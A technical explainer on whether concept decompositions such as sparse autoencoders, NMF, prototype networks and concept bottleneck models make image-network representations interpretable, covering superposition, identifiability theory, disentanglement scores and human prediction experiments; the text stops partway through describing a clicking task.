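# Testing whether concept decompositions make neural networks' image representations more interpretable

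## What a concept decomposition is and what it claims

A concept decomposition re-expresses what an image-recognition network computes internally as a combination of parts, each of which should stand for one concept, such as a dog, a striped texture or a patch of sky. Researchers build these decompositions because people can make little sense of the raw numbers inside a network. The methods range from ordinary clustering to networks that compare a bird's head with stored examples of heads. Their developers usually claim that each part of the new description represents one concept and that people find the description easier to understand. Testing this takes some care because it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

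### From an image to a vector of activations

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Each layer of the network turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called activations. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and ends with a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with hundreds or thousands of activations in each cell. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six transformers that produce 196 or 256 patch vectors per image, each with 384 or 768 numbers. To describe the whole image with a single vector, researchers average the patch vectors or use a summary vector that many transformers compute alongside them.

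We call this vector h. The lower part of the network turns the image into h, and the upper part turns h into scores for the possible classes. A concept decomposition operates on h.

A neuron is one position in the vector. (In a convolutional network the counterpart is a channel, which has one activation in every cell of the grid.) The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. Suppose one neuron's images show dogs, violins and open ocean, which no single word covers. When the neuron fires on a new image, we can't tell from its activation which of the three is present, so we can't say what the neuron adds to the network's output.

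Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts; a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The neuron for dogs, violins and oceans is invented, but real networks have similar ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has several. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in it that responds to lipstick and boars, and in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. Dreyer and colleagues also show two fairly monosemantic neurons in ResNet-50, one for lines and one for the structure of coral.

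The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, one active concept looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition depends on how often features are active. They trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90%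 it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has no more concepts than neurons, if the concept directions do not line up with the neurons.

Superposition can make images of different concepts produce the same activations. Suppose a dog produces activations of (0.6, 0.8) in neurons A and B, a violin produces (1, 0), and an ocean produces (0.6, −0.8). Neuron A is polysemantic because all three concepts raise it, and the pair is in superposition because three concepts share two dimensions. If an image contains only one of the concepts, the two activations together identify it. But an image of a dog beside the ocean produces the sum of their activations, (1.2, 0), which a strong violin would also produce.

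### The common form and its variants

Most decompositions write the activation vector as a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a concept direction, each z is the strength of that concept in the image, and m is the dictionary size. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that several methods developed separately all minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this formula, but place different constraints on the strengths and directions.

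K-means clustering allows one non-zero weight per input, so the dog on the beach has to count as a dog or as an ocean. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions and picks those along which the activations vary most. That guarantees the best reconstruction for a given number of directions, but it can miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class "dog", because something that is always there adds no variation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) bans negative numbers. Concepts can then only add up and never cancel, which tends to produce recognisable parts. Fel and colleagues ran all three on the last layer before classification in ResNet-50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes:

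| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of weights at zero | Instability across data samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | one concept per input | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | no negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the weighted sum but computes the weights with a small trained network. Its encoder produces the feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

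z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the concept directions. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most features to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. Newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. The dictionary is usually larger than the space it describes: Colin and colleagues used an expansion factor of 10, which gives 7,680 features for a 768-dimensional vector, with 38 allowed to be active at a time.

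The two-neuron example shows how an encoder can undo superposition, and where it fails. Projecting the activations for a lone dog onto the three concept directions gives 1 for dog, 0.6 for violin and −0.28 for ocean. If the encoder then subtracts a threshold of 0.6 and sets negative values to zero, only the dog feature remains active. The same steps isolate the correct feature for a lone violin or ocean. They fail for the dog on the beach, whose activations are (1.2, 0), because the violin feature comes out strongest. The violin feature alone can also reproduce these activations, so it is their sparsest explanation.

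SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store human-understandable concepts as directions and add them together. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even if an SAE has more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions and few active features at once, its directions may not match anything a person would recognise. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a match either, because many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and no unsupervised method can identify the right one without further assumptions.

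Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are new networks, trained so that their predictions have to pass through the concepts. The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues built to identify birds (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). Each prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell of the network's 7 by 7 grid. The network computes the squared distance δ between the prototype and every cell, converts each distance into a similarity, log((δ + 1)/(δ + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest similarity. Class scores are weighted sums of these highest similarities. During training, the method moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so that a person can look at it. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to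 a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead of example patches. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one function to predict 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, and a second to predict the species from the predicted attributes alone. They trained the two separately, one after the other, or jointly with a weighted sum of both errors. Labelling every image by hand is expensive, so in later versions a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, scores each image for them (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). In either version, a concept's score may carry information about the class beyond what the concept's name means, a fault known as leakage.

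*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) argues that concept bottleneck models and SAEs share the same geometry. Both put non-negative weights on a set of directions in activation space. Human labels determine these directions in a concept bottleneck model, whereas an SAE learns them from the data alone.

The last group of methods splits a single polysemantic neuron. Dreyer and colleagues assume that different concepts reach a neuron by different routes through the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most, they calculate how much every neuron in that lower layer contributed, then cluster the images by these contributions. In the running example, this should put the dog images in one cluster, the violins in another and the oceans in a third. They treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron and leave the network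 itself unchanged.

Hesse and colleagues build the split into the network by replacing the clock-and-cauliflower channel with three channels. The first drops the incoming connections that matter mainly for cauliflower, and the second drops those that matter mainly for clocks. Connections in neither group appear in both channels, so the third channel includes them with a weight of −1 to cancel the duplication. The network's output does not change.

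### Three claims that come apart

A decomposition is interpretable if people can tell what its features respond to, as measured by a stated task. It is disentangled if each feature varies with one concept and not with the others. It is faithful if it reproduces what the original network computes. For each pair of these properties, there are decompositions that have one but not the other. Chiaburu and colleagues complain that most evaluations of vision SAEs measure something like sparsity or reconstruction and assume that human understanding follows.

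A feature can be interpretable without being disentangled. One known fault of SAEs is that they merge concepts that often occur together into one feature (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*). If most dogs in the training photographs wear a lead, a feature might fire only for a dog on a lead. That feature would be easy to name, but it would not separate the dog from the lead. A feature can also be disentangled without being interpretable. Elhage and colleagues observe that a network may pick up a real regularity, such as an important chemical structure, for which people have no concept yet. Colin and colleagues extracted SAE features from six transformers in the same way and asked people to click where a feature would fire on a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer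 trained on class labels and 71 for DINOv2, a network of similar size trained without labels. The study did not establish that the two sets of features were equally well disentangled, so the gap only suggests that interpretability can vary separately from disentanglement.

The difference between interpretability and faithfulness is easier to see. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs in 27 combinations of design, network and dataset, and every one explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations. They also had a language model describe each feature in words and then predict its activations from the description. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The test may account for some of this shortfall, because it loses visual detail when it turns image patches into captions, but accurate reconstruction clearly did not guarantee interpretable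 features. Concept bottleneck models have the opposite problem. Their concepts have names, but the concept scores explain the bottleneck model's own predictions rather than those of an existing network, and the two can differ in accuracy. The version that Koh and colleagues trained in two separate parts misclassified 24.0% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

A decomposition can be faithful without being disentangled. The original neurons reproduce the network perfectly, yet one of them fires for dogs, violins and oceans. Hesse and colleagues split a channel in two without changing the network's output, and the new channels separate the two concepts well but not completely. The first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation on images of its own concept and −9% on images of the other. For the second channel, the figures were 125% and −21%. An artificial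 image optimised to activate the clock channel still contains faint cauliflower.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs could recover known directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active far more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active, and the best recovered 43%. Conversely, a dictionary that kept only a clean dog direction would be perfectly disentangled but would reproduce almost none of the network's activations.

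### Why "improves" needs a comparison

A claim that a decomposition improves interpretability compares it with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Comparing it with the original neurons shows whether the decomposition was worth adding, but the neurons can be easy to beat. If a neuron's top images show dogs, violins and the ocean, sorting them by almost any visual property will produce groups that each look more uniform than the full set.

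Another decomposition is a harder baseline to beat. Dreyer and colleagues compared their clustering of lower-layer contributions with clustering of the neuron's own layer, and theirs gave tighter and better separated groups of images. They measured this with CLIP, so the result concerns visual similarity as CLIP encodes it, and they leave evaluation with human feedback to future work.

Neither comparison rules out that meaningless features would score just as high. Testing this requires a random control, which runs the same test on random or untrained features. Korznikov and colleagues tried a partial version on language models. They forced every concept direction in an SAE to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point and trained the rest as usual. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted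 edits to the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This shows that an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence on its own, but it does not prove that trained features are meaningless, because a turn of up to 37 degrees leaves room for real learning.

In image networks, too, some scores fail to favour trained SAEs over random ones. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of a concept bottleneck model's directions an SAE's directions could rebuild. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the trained SAE scored 0.17 and a random one 0.87, because randomly scattered directions can approximate almost anything. When they instead predicted the bottleneck model's concept scores from the SAE's activations, the trained SAE scored 0.71 and the random one 0.32. Klotz and colleagues tested a popular score that measures how similar a feature's top images are, and found that it was barely different for trained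 SAEs than for untrained ones or random activations. The control also has to match the trained SAE in size, because a larger dictionary has more chances to fit a human label by luck. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they match features to labelled attributes.

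## What theory says about recovering separate concepts

Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, so good reconstruction doesn't show which of them, if any, contains the network's own concepts. Researchers faced the same problem earlier when they tried to learn disentangled representations of images. They assumed that a few hidden quantities, called factors of variation, generate each image. For a picture of a disc, these might be its size and brightness. The factors are identifiable if a method can recover each one separately from the available data, though possibly in a different order and with its values encoded differently.

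### Why images alone do not determine their factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot single out a disentangled representation. Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors, z₁ to z_d, with a probability density. It states that infinitely many reversible functions f turn these factors into new ones, f(z), such that

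- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

The second condition means that changing any one of the old factors changes all the new ones, so the two sets are completely entangled.

The proof constructs such a function. The function first replaces each factor with its percentile, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then converts each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. Independent standard normal values form a round cloud, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The function applies a rotation that mixes every coordinate into every other, then reverses the first two steps. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones.

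Suppose the size and brightness of the discs are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. We convert both to normal values, rotate them by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to the 0 to 1 scale. A disc with size and brightness both at 0.5 keeps the coordinates 0.5 and 0.5. If we enlarge the disc to 0.84 and leave its brightness alone, its normal values become (1, 0). The rotation turns these into (0.71, 0.71), which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76, so changing only the size has changed both new coordinates. The new pair can still describe every disc and produce the same pictures equally often. If a method is trained only on the pictures, they provide no evidence for one description over the other, and a representation that disentangles one pair must entangle the other.

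The theorem applies to arbitrary ways of generating images from independent factors, so it does not rule out that a method could succeed on particular data by exploiting their structure. Locatello and colleagues say that success requires inductive biases, meaning built-in assumptions that favour some solutions, and that these must match the data. They also note that statisticians had known since 1999 that independent sources generally cannot be recovered after a nonlinear mixture. Their own contribution was to explicitly construct a completely entangled alternative.

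A simpler version of the problem affects concept decompositions. If directions D and strengths z reconstruct the activations as Dz, then so do directions DA⁻¹ and strengths Az, for any invertible matrix A. Only extra constraints, such as perpendicular directions, non-negative numbers or sparsity, can rule out the alternatives. Whether the remaining solution contains the network's concepts depends on whether those constraints are true of the network.

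### Two scores for separation

To measure disentanglement, researchers usually generate images from known factors and compare these with the learned features. The mutual information gap comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, who are not the team behind ProtoPNet. The mutual information I(z; v) is the amount by which knowing feature z reduces our uncertainty about factor v. Dividing it by the total uncertainty, the entropy H(v), gives a share between 0 and 1. For each of K factors, the score takes the two most informative features and subtracts the lower share from the higher:

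MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

If the best feature removes 80% of the uncertainty about size and the next best removes 10%, size contributes 0.7 to the average. In the rotated description of the discs, both features carry equal information about size and equal information about brightness, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 if two features duplicate each other perfectly, even when neither responds to anything else. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted a single feature for each factor. But for a large dictionary with several features per concept, a low score does not prove that concepts are mixed.

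The disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, starts from the features instead. They train one predictor per factor, with all the features as inputs, and record how important each feature is to each prediction. For feature i, they rescale the importances so that they add up to 1 across the K factors. If Pᵢⱼ is the rescaled importance for factor j, the score is

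Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

which is 1 minus the entropy of the importances. With two factors the logarithm has base 2. For a feature with importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, and the score is about 0.53. With importances of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the score is 0. A feature that matters for only one factor scores 1. The overall score is an average weighted by each feature's total importance, so that unused features hardly count.

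Because the base of the logarithm is the number of factors, the same mixture scores higher when researchers have labelled more of them:

| Importances for two factors (zero for the rest) | 2 factors | 10 factors | 112 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A feature split evenly between two of the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used would score 0.85, so scores from data sets with different numbers of factors are hard to compare.

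The type of predictor also affects the score. Eastwood and Williams tested several methods on rendered images of a teapot with five known factors: two viewing angles and three colour values. PCA scored 0.29 with a linear predictor and 0.50 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. InfoGAN, an image generator trained to have informative inputs, scored 0.75 and 0.91 respectively. The ranking was the same with both predictors. Eastwood and Williams also warn that the score is invalid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, because the features' alignment with the factors is then arbitrary.

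A companion score, completeness, measures whether a single feature captures each factor. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied both scores to SAEs trained on language models, using sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement was high, but completeness was low. Most features responded to one concept, but a simple classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. The result shows that an SAE can separate concepts and still spread each one across many features, although the study did not test image networks.

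*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) linked such scores to identifiability. If disentanglement, completeness and prediction of the factors are all perfect, each true factor has its own feature. The features can be in any order, and a feature need not be a simple rescaling of its factor. All of these scores require the true factors, which nobody has in full for photographs.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

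The theorem did not settle whether existing methods happened to have the right built-in assumptions. In 2018 the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty keeps these numbers close to a simple distribution. Locatello and colleagues trained six variants on seven data sets of simple images with known factors, using six penalty strengths per variant and 50 random seeds per strength. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

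On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which models were well disentangled.

Settings did not transfer well either. The researchers chose the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly selected model. With a new seed but the same data and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too. A developer without labels could therefore train a disentangled model by luck and not know it. The longer version, *A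 Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered over 14,000 models and added that a model can count as disentangled on one measure but not on another.

The study used small networks trained on toy images and did not include SAEs. Its figures are now of historical interest, but its design is still a good template for testing decompositions because it separates the effect of the method from that of the random seed.

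### What extra information recovers

Pairs of images can supply the missing information. If two pictures of discs differ only in size, the original description changes in one number and the rotated description changes in two, so anyone who knows that exactly one factor changed can reject the rotated version. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that it is enough to know how many factors changed between the images, without knowing which. The proof assumes continuous factors, a smooth and reversible process that generates the images, unlimited data, and enough variation between pairs in the set of factors that stay fixed.

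Their practical method estimates which numbers the two images share and averages them, so both images get the same value for each. They trained over 15,000 models on five data sets, including photographs of a robot arm, and reliably obtained disentangled representations without using labels to choose among the models. Video can supply suitable pairs because little changes between neighbouring frames, but a collection of unrelated photographs like ImageNet does not.

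Other kinds of information also help. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows what labels for some factors, matched pairs and ranked pairs can each guarantee. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) covers factors that change over time or in response to actions. It proves that if each factor depends on few others, and the pattern of dependencies meets a certain criterion, the sparsest model that fits the data recovers the factors up to their order. When the criterion isn't met, some factors stay mixed, and *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) shows how to tell which ones from the pattern of dependencies.

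SAEs rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which few concepts are active in any one image. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a network trained to classify images ends up representing the underlying factors linearly, and that sparse coding can then separate them. Their argument requires that the training task depends on every factor, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the activations preserve the information about the factors. As evidence of linearity, they added a network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. This held across ten such examples, but not when they used raw pixels instead of activations. The result supports the idea that concepts add up, but ten examples can't show that an SAE would find the right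 concepts.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, are more pessimistic about the separating step. They analysed a simplified SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. In one of their examples, three true features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and share two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. These two nearly cancel, leaving activations of (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE for this arrangement returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It rebuilds the activations exactly, but it ranks the first feature above the second and misses the third entirely.

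Cui and colleagues also proved that the SAE recovers the true features when they are so rare that two almost never occur together. Photographs rarely meet this condition, because they usually show several things at once, like the dog on the beach. Better training may relax the condition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training algorithm that adapts the SAE's offsets and provably recovers all the features, but only for data that follow a particular statistical model.

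Related concepts cause another problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a feature can fail to fire when its concept is plainly present, because more specific features have absorbed it. For example, an SAE with a spaniel feature can use one fewer active feature by leaving the general dog feature off whenever a spaniel appears. The sparsity objective causes this whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not fix it.

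### Each sparse autoencoder assumes a geometry

Even with the right level of sparsity, an SAE can find only concepts whose arrangement in activation space suits its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives what each common SAE design assumes about this arrangement from the region of activation space where a feature can be active.

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant in which a feature has to exceed a learned threshold. For example, suppose that small, medium and large objects produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A feature that switches on at 1.5 fires for both medium and large objects, and no single threshold isolates the medium ones.

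A TopK SAE keeps only the K most active features for each input, so the features' regions can have more complicated shapes, but the design still assumes that concepts differ in angle. Using the same K for every input also assumes that all concepts are equally complex, but some need several dimensions. For example, researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

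Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well individual features matched a cluster. The score is 1 only if a feature fires for every point in the cluster and no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary could not separate. In another test, with five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

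They then built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from the input to learned reference points and can vary the number of active features. It scored 1 on both the easy and the hard cluster. They also trained all four designs on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes, with 200 features each. SpaDE's best features matched the classes most closely, and matched a few perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps.

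The artificial clusters were chosen to break the older designs' assumptions, so they show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. The image test treats whole classes as concepts and does not cover overlapping concepts, such as a dog and a beach in the same picture. SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept into overly narrow cases. Still, the results mean that a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because another SAE might find it.

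### Why separation is not enough for understanding

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that people might not understand a representation even if it separated every factor, because a representation is interpretable only to a particular observer with their own concepts. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation that would mean nothing to a patient. A colour-blind person may be unable to see a factor that helped produce the image. Conversely, people readily understand the redness of an apple, although most don't understand the biological processes that cause it.

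They propose that a representation should be aligned with the observer's concepts, so that the observer can transfer the names of these concepts to the features. Imagine a set of knobs, one for each of the observer's concepts, and a display of the features. In the simplest case, where the concepts can change independently, alignment has two conditions:

- Each feature responds to only one knob and stays still when the others turn.
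- Turning that knob steadily in one direction moves the feature steadily in one direction, at least on average.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is an additional requirement. Suppose a feature depends only on size, but has a value of 0.4 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.1 for large ones. With a flexible predictor, it could get a perfect score on the Eastwood and Williams measure, because it helps predict only size. Yet a person watching it would struggle to see that it tracks size. The condition is a deliberately cautious proposal about what people need. Marconato and colleagues argue for it on theoretical grounds and do not test whether people find aligned features easier to name.

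Alignment also rules out leakage. In one example, a model learns to score shape and size from fully labelled pictures in which every object is centred. When the objects later move, these scores predict better than chance whether an object is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. The labels matched each score to the right concept but did not keep information about position out of the scores.

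Human labels are therefore useful but not sufficient, and they are also expensive. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared methods that learn named concepts with methods that learn disentangled factors, using simple generated images. Concept bottleneck models and a VAE trained on pairs of images both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to predict the concepts with average accuracy above 60%. The concept bottleneck models made better use of the labels.

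A third method extracted concepts from a network already trained on another task, using only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the total. It was less accurate on concepts that the network's task depended on less. This is a weakness when the goal is to list every concept in an image, but it may help show what the network computes, since training does little to preserve information that the network does not use. However, a failed extraction does not prove that the information is absent.

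The paired VAE had a different bias, towards "loud" concepts, which change the image most. It learned these before quiet ones, and it predicted the quiet ones much worse when the object's position was made especially loud. Kazhdan and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction error, which falls most when a model reproduces large changes in the image, regardless of what they mean to people. Concept bottleneck models, which learn from the labels directly, were much less affected. SAEs also minimise a reconstruction error, but on activations instead of pixels. Those that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data mostly recovered the directions that were active most often. A rare or faint concept can strongly affect a prediction but contribute little to the reconstruction error.

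## Experiments in which people predict what a feature responds to

Researchers usually test whether people understand a feature by showing them examples of what activates it, then asking them to predict how it will respond to a new image. Good predictions show that participants have learned something about the feature, even if they can't put it into words.

### Choosing between two images

The task that most later studies adapted comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They worked with GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, and wanted to know whether synthetic images help people understand its channels. To make such an image, an algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the channel responds strongly. Ordinary photographs served as the baseline.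 A trial with photographs runs as follows:

1. The researchers pass 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate one channel.
2. The participant sees nine reference images from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen, and nine from the bottom on the other.
3. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the channel strongly and the other weakly.
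4. The participant picks the one that they think activates the channel strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
5. The screen shows the correct answer.

In the first experiment, ten participants judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the query images alone did not reveal the answer. In a second experiment with 23 participants, there was no significant difference between lay people and people who knew such networks well. The number of examples mattered more, with accuracy rising from 73% with a single strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

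Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the task to nine networks. They drew 84 units (neurons or channels) at random from each, and 30 people judged each unit. Participants had to pass practice trials and answer at least four of five obvious trials correctly, which left 76,000 usable responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% on all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. These results did not support the idea that extra neurons make units clearer by reducing the need for superposition.

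Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, which is one reason researchers have looked for automatic substitutes for human judgement.

### What a correct choice can hide

A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two query images come from opposite extremes of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with the same reference images but less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in the new one. Participants had learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but much less about how it responds to other images.

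A correct choice also doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic. Suppose the neuron for dogs, violins and oceans responds equally to all three, and each of the nine references is equally likely to show any of them. If the correct query image shows the ocean, the chance that none of the references does is (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%. As long as the other query image resembles none of the references, a participant who looks for a match, and guesses if there is none, will be right about 99% of the time. The task therefore measures whether people can recognise what activates a unit, which they can do even when the unit is polysemantic.

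Participants can succeed without learning what activates the unit. Suppose the weakly activating reference images all show corn, and so does one of the query images. A participant can pick the other query image knowing only that the unit does not detect corn. Three participants told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These images give almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B32.

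| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60% | 53% |
| Difference | 23 points | 27 points |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 57.4% |

ResNet-50 scored higher in the original task, but ViT-B32 scores higher once we subtract each network's own baseline. Colin and colleagues rightly conclude that raw scores from this task can't rank networks, but the new ranking is also uncertain. The last row of the table uses a common correction for guessing, which divides each network's gain over its baseline by its largest possible gain (40 points for ResNet-50 and 47 for ViT-B32). On this measure the two networks tie. Subtraction also assumes that people rely on elimination equally in both versions of the task, but they may rely on it more when the other examples are useless. The original gap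 of three points was small, since Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that only a difference of about ten points would matter in practice.

### Clicking and naming

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants have no wrong image to reject. Both begin by explaining a feature in the same way, with a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph that shows where the feature fires. The heatmaps come from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

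In the clicking task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature fires. The researchers compute a heatmap for this photograph too, and find the percentile p of the clicked pixel, meaning the share of pixels with a lower or equal value. They also find the percentile m of the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

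A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Suppose a feature fires in one small region, so 70% of the pixels have below-average heat and m is 0.7. A click at the 91st percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

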